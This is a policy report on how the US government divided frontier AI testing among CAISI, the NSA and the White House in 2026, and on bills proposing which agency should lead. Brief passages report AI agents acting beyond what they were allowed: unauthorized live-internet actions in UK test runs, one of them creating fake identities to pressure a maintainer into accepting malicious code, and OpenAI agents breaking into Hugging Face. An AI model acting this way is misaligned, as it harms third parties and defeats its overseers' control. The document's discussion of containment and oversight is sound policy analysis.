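| June 12: export controls | Amazon's researchers; Commerce also claims its own evaluation | Lutnick |
| June 26: partial return of Mythos 5 | Commerce, which did not name the office responsible | Lutnick |
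| June 26: limited release of GPT-5.6 | Unnamed officials, who compared it with Mythos | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
| June 30: end of the controls | CAISI and Anthropic tested the safeguards | Lutnick |
| July 9: wide release of GPT-5.6 | CAISI and OpenAI | OpenAI |

Evidence of a government test is weakest for the ban itself. Detailed accounts of June 11 and 12 by Herrera and Nolan and by Axios don't mention anyone from CAISI or the NSA checking Amazon's report. By June 18 CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington.

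That day two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick who had prepared the technical evaluations. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler gave a partial answer in July, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job. He did not describe any test that CAISI had completed before Commerce sent its letter, about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

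Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued that the government needs a credible evaluator and a legal power suited to the evaluator's findings. Officials without such a power fall back on emergency tools made for other purposes, and they may act on unchecked claims if there is no credible evaluator. He suggested matching the remedy to the danger, so that a narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring.

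Putting testing and export controls in one department does not ensure that a test comes before a ban. CAISI and BIS both answer to Lutnick, and the ban still came before any publicly known CAISI test of the jailbreak. Giving the NSA the lead on testing would not have stopped Lutnick either. A law could require a written technical finding before Commerce restricts a model, whichever agency produces it.

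There is also an argument for keeping the two jobs apart. CAISI's testers had not publicly supported the ban, so they had less reason to defend it when they later examined the safeguards. Testers who had recommended it might have found it harder to report that the old safeguards were strong.

It is hard to know whether an earlier test would have changed Lutnick's mind. Officials may have had classified evidence about Chinese access that no test would have revealed. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the ban, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Officials may have treated OpenAI more gently because it had better relations with the White House, because they stepped in at an earlier stage, or because no one had reported a jailbreak.

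## June to December 2026: the NSA's role grows and CAISI answers to the White House

On June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. The newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Its headline linked the change to growing national-security concerns. CAISI had published its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 less than six weeks earlier.

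In the following weeks CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The public learned about both tests mainly from the two companies, which wanted to sell the models.

CAISI may have kept some freedom to report on Chinese models. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute probably came out after the halt, because Anthropic was still using the older Kimi K2.7 for comparison at the end of June. CAISI had instructions in the AI Action Plan to publish its evaluations of Chinese models, so an exception for them would make sense. But the exception would make American models look safer than they are, since readers would see only the flaws of Chinese models.

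Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the halt in a June 26 letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He sent copies to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd evidently thought the White House, rather than Lutnick, had made the decision.

Budd wanted the NSA involved and called its expertise critical for dealing with threats such as foreign spies stealing American AI technology. He also thought CAISI was useful because its published findings help outside researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible," publish its research.

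It is hard to decide how much CAISI can publish. If it reports that a model can break into hospital networks, hospitals learn of the danger, but criminals also learn which model to use. CAISI could delay such a report until the hospitals had fixed the problem, or publish the score without the details. If it stopped publishing results altogether, hospitals would get no warning.

### The August 1 deadline

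The agencies had until August 1 to finish the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 required. On August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official did not say whether the benchmark or the NSA director's threshold was also ready.

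The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House kept the framework private anyway, and the official said it would not "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended briefings on August 4. They told Axios that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk." The June order, by contrast, covers models that pass the NSA director's threshold for hacking. Under the framework as described, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be covered even if it was poor at hacking. Alternatively, the sources may have been describing the hacking threshold loosely. A developer would need to know which is right to tell whether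 its model was covered.

The framework leaves out open models and doesn't restrict them after release. The NSA can still download and test an open model, but by then everyone else can download it too. On the same day as the briefings, Cairncross told a cybersecurity conference that he wanted American open models to become the world's first choice. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) said the exclusion raises the question of how the government will assess the risks of technology it is promoting. Cairncross argued that conventional regulation would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the process. He preferred a flexible arrangement in which companies and officials share information.

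The exclusion could help or hurt companies that make open models. They avoid a review that might slow them down, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved," according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

During the 30-day review, the government must keep a borrowed model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models." Nolan read this as applying to the developer's own staff, who would then have to do without their best model for up to a month. But the June order requires the framework to address insider risks while the government has a model, so the limit may apply to government employees instead. If Nolan is right, joining would be a much greater burden for a company that relies on its own models to write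 code.

Government testers can also lose control of a model, which is a good reason for strict storage rules. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake online identities and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

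Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine roughly what customers would get, but the developer would have little time to fix problems. The arrangement also misses risks that arise while a company uses a model internally. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. A review that starts 30 days before release would not have prevented the break-in.

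### Who joined and who receives the models

It is unclear whether any company has formally joined. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies came to Washington for the August 4 meeting. Nolan also listed Google and reported that the companies had agreed to the arrangement. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House did not announce any agreements. The companies may have expressed support without signing anything.

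Larger companies knew much more about the framework than smaller ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Officials had told the companies at the meeting that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, although they did not intend to publish it.

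The framework puts no single agency in charge of reviewing the models, according to Axios. The newsletter *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* names the National Cyber Director's office as the one that met with the companies (Coleman, 2026). That suggests the White House was managing relations with developers, a role Lutnick had given to CAISI.

Companies were already sharing models with the government without the framework. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini's report does not identify the agency that received it.

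The secrecy drew complaints from both parties and from groups that seldom agree. Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

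The framework was still unpublished on September 9, when 28 groups asked Trump to release it. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the liberal Center for American Progress. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asks for the framework's standards, requirements and procedures but accepts that some parts may need to stay secret. The groups argued that sharing these details only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed the details to write good laws.

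The administration has a reasonable case for hiding the threshold, since a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. This does not justify keeping secret the rules for handing over a model or for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, so even the UK government may not know whether it could be one.

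### The NSA asks for "all" the models

On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would use it. He said many conversations were taking place with frontier developers but did not name any of the developers.

DiMolfetta pointed out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA could use a model through the company's ordinary service, run a copy on a government system, or borrow a model to test the security of classified networks. A company might agree to ordinary use, which makes the NSA another customer, but refuse to hand over an unreleased model. Kosiba did not disclose whether any developer had provided one, and his remarks did not establish that the framework was fully operating.

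He seemed at least as interested in using the models as in judging them. The *New York Times*, which DiMolfetta cites, reported in August that the NSA was trying out Anthropic's Mythos on the defenses of American military networks and studying whether the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA was therefore a customer of a company whose models its director could designate as "covered."

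Breaking Defense quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complaining that the NSA makes that designation using a benchmark "you can't see or contest." A developer can still refuse to lend a model, but it may not want to refuse an agency that buys its products and classifies its models, especially after Commerce took Anthropic's models offline in June.

### Civilian testing continues

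NIST and CAISI kept working on evaluation during these months. In July, NIST started a program called AI Technology Evaluation. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it made with CAISI. The halt on CAISI's own reports did not stop the release because Scale was the publisher.

Because the June order covers only hacking, CAISI could work on chemistry without competing with the NSA. If this pattern continued, the NSA would lead on hacking, mostly in secret, and civilian testers would do more of the work on other risks.

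CAISI also had support from the companies it tests. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing, according to ABC News. OpenAI had worked closely with CAISI on GPT-5.6 and might reasonably prefer a tester it knew to a changing group of White House officials.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and issued an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. This is probably why CAISI's new name includes "Super Intelligence".

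Six AI companies made their promises in a separate document, a voluntary accord they signed with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

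Someone needs to check how well companies police themselves. CAISI or the NSA could have taken that job, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. In May, Cairncross's office had proposed putting a large testing center under the Director of National Intelligence, but the June order did not adopt the idea. The force gave Clayton a leading role in AI policy, though no public account describes the force as a testing center.

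The appointment probably strengthened the NSA's position, since Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Commerce has no comparable official leading the force. The White House has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, for a report on AI's risks, so it will not depend only on the intelligence agencies for advice.

### CAISI's staff report to the White House

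In early November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. CAISI had no permanent director at the time, which may have made it easier for the White House to step in. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

Critics worry that politics will now influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could change or bury findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, said she hoped the government would put "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in charge of such decisions.

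Others think CAISI could benefit from being closer to the president. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and officials who see its work regularly might give it more money. The White House could also settle disputes between CAISI and the NSA, which Lutnick cannot do because the NSA belongs to another department.

So far, there is more evidence for the worry about CAISI's independence. The White House had reportedly already made CAISI take down an announcement in May and stop publishing its findings in June, while extra money and influence are still only a hope.

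However, CAISI was never very independent. It already answered to Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet who had used its DeepSeek evaluation to promote American AI. Reporting to the White House may add a second political boss, but it matters more whether either boss can change what the testers write.

An informal arrangement makes that hard to find out. When NIST gave the NSA more influence over computer security in 1989, the two agencies signed a memorandum, which Congress's auditors could read and object to clause by clause. If a White House official tells CAISI's staff over the phone to drop a finding, there may be no record for Congress to review.

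### The encryption warning and the "secret regulatory regime"

In December it emerged that the NSA had been more involved in private than officials had admitted. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The private conversations with the administration had begun in the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

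The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether they all did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research and use it to break encryption. In early December, the NSA issued a public warning and guidance on upgrading encryption, sooner than the companies had expected.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

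The NSA was an obvious agency to consult, since it has spent decades making and breaking codes. But the companies also briefed CAISI, so they still treated Commerce as a point of contact. Officials went further than the voluntary framework when they asked companies to pause a line of research.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime." He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models." If he is right, the government has been doing in private roughly what the June order was supposed to rule out and the September accord left to the companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned in August that the White House was creating a "de facto licensing regime."

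The evidence for this is limited. VandeHei did not name the models, his sources or the legal power officials used. His "several models" could include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which Commerce and the White House had publicly restricted in June. His report supports the claim that the NSA influences releases but does not establish that the agency has blocked one on its own.

VandeHei called the approach "smart, proactive thinking" and described the NSA as the only federal agency able to red-team the best models. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, so that claim is doubtful for testing in general, though the NSA may well be the only agency that could handle a sudden failure of encryption.

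### Who does what in December 2026

The table compares the formal division of the four jobs with what officials had reportedly done by December 6.

| Job | Formal arrangement | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a model can do | Treasury, NSA and CISA build the classified hacking benchmark; CAISI tests under its own agreements with developers | The NSA examines unreleased models, according to VandeHei; CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's safeguards in the summer, but has largely stopped publishing |
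| Setting the threshold of concern | The NSA's director, for hacking only | The threshold is secret; Axios' sources described a broader, undefined test of "national security risks" |
| Advising on a release | No single agency; the developer decides | Officials from several offices review models; the National Cyber Director's office has dealt with developers; the NSA sometimes slows releases, according to VandeHei |
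| Restricting a model | Commerce, through export controls | Lutnick used this power against Anthropic in June; VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but not which agency did so |

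## 2025 and 2026: bills that would settle the lead by statute

A statute would secure an agency's lead more firmly than an executive order, because it would stay in force until it expired or Congress changed it. Members of both parties have proposed several such laws. The main bills would give the lead to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency, and none would give it to the NSA.

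### Obernolte's bill for CAISI

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on June 18, 2026. Five Republicans and two Democrats co-sponsored it, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) replaced Obernolte's original text. It would keep CAISI in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests covering hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CAISI already does this, so the main change is that a commerce secretary could no longer close the center without going back to Congress. The director would also be entitled to take part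 in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

Commerce would have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems that the center covers. It would have to coordinate with the Director of National Intelligence, CISA and the president's science office, but the bill gives the NSA no named role. The bill would leave Executive Order 14409 in place, so the government could end up with a public Commerce threshold and a secret NSA threshold for hacking ability, and a model might meet only one of them.

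The director "may" publish the center's evaluations but would not have to. The center could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent. It is unclear whether this would cover the score of a model that a developer had lent to the center. If it did, American companies could block unflattering results, while the center could freely publish results for Chinese models it had downloaded.

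The clause would also bar any government from using a developer's information to regulate the related activity. If the center found a serious danger in a borrowed model, Commerce might be unable to cite the finding as a reason to restrict the model. This would make it safer for companies to cooperate, but the tests would be less useful to anyone deciding what to do about a dangerous model.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, twice what CAISI receives now, and the center would expire five years after enactment. The center could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president. Obernolte himself called the money "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed $100 million a year and no limit on the number of experts, then withdrew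 both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but worried about hurting the bill's chances.

The bill's greatest weakness is that it expressly denies the center regulatory, rulemaking and enforcement authority, so a developer could stop sending models at any time after the bill became law. Supporters can reply that five leading American developers have already agreed to testing, and that a bill without compulsion won every vote in the committee.

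### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte had released a much larger proposal with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on June 4. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft, would write CAISI into law and give it 27 duties, from evaluating models to listing the occupations that most need AI training.

The most important new duty would be to license private companies, called independent verification organizations, to examine AI developers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one, much as public companies hire auditors. The verifiers would report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI could refer violations to the attorney general, and a developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. CAISI would keep running its own evaluations, which the draft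 does not make compulsory.

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years. CAISI could also charge fees to the verifiers and large developers, and spend the proceeds without an appropriation from Congress. No other bill comes as close to giving the testers a protected budget. But the part that creates CAISI and its fees would expire after three years.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics disliked the audits and the data-sharing requirement. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan "significant pushback", as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The sponsors responded with a narrower bill.

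### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the House on July 23. It keeps the private verifiers but transfers the licensing from CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the secretary would appoint. The bill does not mention CAISI and provides no funding except fees to cover the cost of registering developers. If Congress also passed H.R. 9363, Commerce would have a testing center and a separate licensing office, with no instructions for working together.

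A developer would need a verifier only if, over the previous three years, it had taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would have access to the company's staff, records and systems, and would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. The developer would then publish a redacted report.

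The verifier has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No test score can settle this, because the verifier has to weigh the model's usefulness against a small chance of disaster.

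Supporters say the high thresholds would spare smaller companies. In a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of leaving them to fifty states. The bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, and the override would have no expiry date.

A more serious objection is that the companies would choose and pay their own examiners, so a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one. To guard against this, the bill would let the under secretary order extra assessments and revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be unsafe. These powers would work only if the under secretary had experts who could tell a good assessment from a bad one, and the bill provides no money to hire them. It also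 protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits, which gives them less reason to be careful.

### How an emergency order would work

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, and a developer could sue to stop an official who tried. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need their agreement. The NSA would have no formal role.

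The act might have changed how Anthropic's Fable 5 was shut down. Anthropic says it got 90 minutes' warning. If the act had been in force on June 12, 2026, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had issued a provisional order that day, he would have had to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent. He would also have had to send Congress a copy of the order within three days.

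If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on June 13, Lutnick would have had until July 13 to decide the matter. The provisional order would have lapsed by July 20 unless he replaced it with a final one. A final order issued on July 20 would have lasted until October 18, and he could have renewed it.

The actual ban lasted 18 days, ending on June 30. The act could have allowed a much longer one, though it would have required written reasons. It would also have barred ordinary legal challenges until Lutnick issued a final order, so an 18-day provisional order might have ended before a judge could review it on anything but constitutional grounds.

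The requirement for a technical test also has gaps. Before making a formal finding, the secretary would have to apply any relevant test methods the department had published. If it had published none, it would not have to test anything, and a provisional order would not need a test even if it had. Lutnick might also have avoided the act altogether, because his letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and Commerce could argue that this is an export-control matter rather than an imminent catastrophic risk.

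### Containment after the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add language to the bill on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted the committee to take up the bill in September.

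The bill as introduced deals with some of the problem. It applies to models that companies use internally, and it would require a developer to report a loss of control within 72 hours of learning about it, though the report would come after the damage. The bill would also require developers to protect a model's weights from theft, but it has no similar rule for keeping the model's agents off the internet during a test.

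### Hawley and Blumenthal: compulsory tests at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a different approach in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would give the Energy Department 90 days to create a mandatory testing program for developers. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, weights and training data on request. Anyone who released an advanced model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

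The department would run classified tests, using attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and give each developer a formal report. It would look for threats to infrastructure and for models that deceive their makers or resist being shut down. Every year it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The program would also develop options, which could include nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence. The bill does not require test results to be published. The program would end after seven years.

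The Energy Department is much larger than CAISI. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, noted that the department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and that its nuclear weapons program has classified supercomputers. The bill, which died, would have given the department's AI work $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill provides no money, so the laboratories would have to take people and computers from other work.

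Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out the bill's lack of funding and called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would grow into active regulation. But developers would only have to take part in the tests, not pass them, so a company could still release a model that did badly. The prediction may well be right in the long run, since the bill requires the department to recommend licensing requirements to Congress.

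This bill and the FRONTIER Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. Under this bill, the Energy Department could change the definition only with Congress's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

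### A national AI laboratory under Commerce

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes to solve Commerce's hiring problem while keeping Commerce in the lead. Commerce would sponsor a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that an outside organization runs for the government under a long-term contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The new laboratory would develop tests, evaluate models and advise on export controls, and an expanded CAISI would supervise it.

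The laboratory could pay more and hire faster than CAISI because its staff would not be civil servants. The federation estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the maximum pay for most federal employees, and that senior researchers earn at least five times as much. The laboratory could not match the highest salaries, but could offer the freedom to publish.

The federation suggests two possible sizes for the laboratory. A prototype would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Commerce could set up the laboratory under existing procurement rules, but Congress would need to fund it.

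Speed is the plan's biggest problem. Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, and developers release several generations of models in that time. The federation proposes starting with the prototype, and CAISI could keep testing in the meantime. Problems could also arise later, and the federation acknowledges complaints that the Energy Department has micromanaged its laboratories and that some centers have drifted beyond their original missions. A laboratory that depended on Commerce for its contract would also not be fully independent of the commerce secretary.

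### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would give the lead to a new cabinet-level agency instead of any existing claimant. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

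A new department would not have Commerce's interest in selling American technology or the NSA's interest in using hacking tools. A more modest Senate bill in the previous Congress, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put the office inside Commerce.

One objection to the bill is that it would stop a huge industry for as long as it took to build a department. Its definition of superintelligence is also broad enough to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which might describe models already on sale. The sponsors answer that companies should not build machines that humans cannot control, and that a pause would keep developers from getting further ahead of the government while it prepared. That argument depends on how dangerous one thinks the next models will be, rather than on which agency is best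 at testing.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides on a release | Compulsory? | Published | Money and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI, under a new name | Developer | No | Director may publish | $20 million a year authorized; ends after 5 years |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI and licensed private verifiers | Developer | Audits only | Summaries of audit findings; developers' safety reports | $100 million a year authorized, plus fees; CAISI provisions end after 3 years |
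| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | Yes, for the largest developers | Redacted assessments and final orders | Registration fees only; no end date |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department | Developer, if it has taken part | Yes | No duty to publish results | None; ends after 7 years |
| National AI laboratory | Contractor-run laboratory under Commerce | Developer | No | Research; no fixed duty | Tens of millions a year, or about $130 million at full size |
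| Sanders and Casar | New department | New department | Yes | Not in the sponsors' summary | Not in the sponsors' summary |

### What a statute could fix

The clearest advantage of a law is **compulsory access** to models. An executive order cannot by itself create a new duty for private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in 2023. Congress could require companies to hand over their models, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose. The law would still be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no business in the United States.

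**A protected budget** is harder to achieve. Authorizing $20 million lets Congress spend up to that amount later but does not provide the money. H.R. 8516, another bill to put CAISI into law, would make even the center's creation "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to Bill Sponsor. The fees in the Great American AI Act draft would avoid the yearly wait for appropriations, but they would make CAISI partly dependent on the companies it watches.

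H.R. 9363, the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act would all let the secretary choose the official in charge, and none sets **a fixed term for the director**. A term might discourage a secretary from replacing a director over an unwelcome report, but it would not prevent this without a rule limiting dismissals. Trump fired FBI director James Comey in the fourth year of a ten-year term.

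**A duty to publish** would have made it harder for the White House to halt CAISI's reports in June 2026. None of these bills clearly requires the government to publish its own evaluation of each model. Any such duty would need an exception for classified information, and the executive branch decides what is classified. Congress could limit how much the government withholds under that exception by requiring it to publish a summary and send the classified details to congressional committees. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for telling Congress about emergency orders.

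No law could supply the expertise to use these powers well. After the Computer Security Act of 1987, NIST depended on the NSA for that expertise. A law also could not easily stop a White House official from phoning a developer to ask it to delay a model. The FRONTIER Act would make an improper restriction unenforceable, but an informal request is already unenforceable, and OpenAI complied with one in June.

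### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. H.R. 9363 got the furthest, with a unanimous committee vote in June. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed no action on the FRONTIER Act since the day it was introduced and referred to two committees. The Great American AI Act remained a draft. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no further action by June 2026. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced his bill on September 3, but a press release from his office that day called the legislation "forthcoming".

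All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Lawmakers could still attach one to a larger bill before then, but they have less than a month. After that, even H.R. 9363 would need a new number and a new committee vote. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and will decide which bills get hearings in the new Congress. The FRONTIER Act may be the easiest to revive, because three of its six original sponsors are Democrats. Trump could veto any bill that limited his control over testing, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

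## The arguments for Commerce and for the intelligence agencies

Few people in the dispute want to exclude either CAISI or the NSA from testing. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Ted Budd, for example, both wanted roles for the NSA and Commerce. They disagree mostly about which agency should deal with developers, whose judgment should prevail when results differ, and who should see the findings.

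### CAISI's agreements and staff

The simplest argument for Commerce is that CAISI already tests frontier models. It has agreements with five leading American developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Gold reported that much of the industry considers it the natural point of contact for testing and standards. Nextgov quoted Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, calling CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work.

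CAISI's staff also have a good reputation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think the center has some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's model alignment work. Some of Gold's sources said CAISI was the only agency with the right staff for the job. VandeHei made a similar claim for the NSA. Both agencies have worked with frontier models, so both claims are probably exaggerated.

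The agreements are a smaller advantage than they seem, because they don't stop a developer from lending the same model to the NSA, whose deputy director said in August that many conversations with developers were under way. CAISI's experience would be harder to copy, because its staff have run complete evaluations since 2024. But there is little public evidence of what those evaluations changed. Transformer noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed no vulnerabilities found by CAISI, though Anthropic later reported that CAISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards.

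### Risks other than hacking

CAISI also has a broader remit than the NSA. The Department of Commerce tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The NSA's formal role covers only hacking, so another agency would still have to check whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

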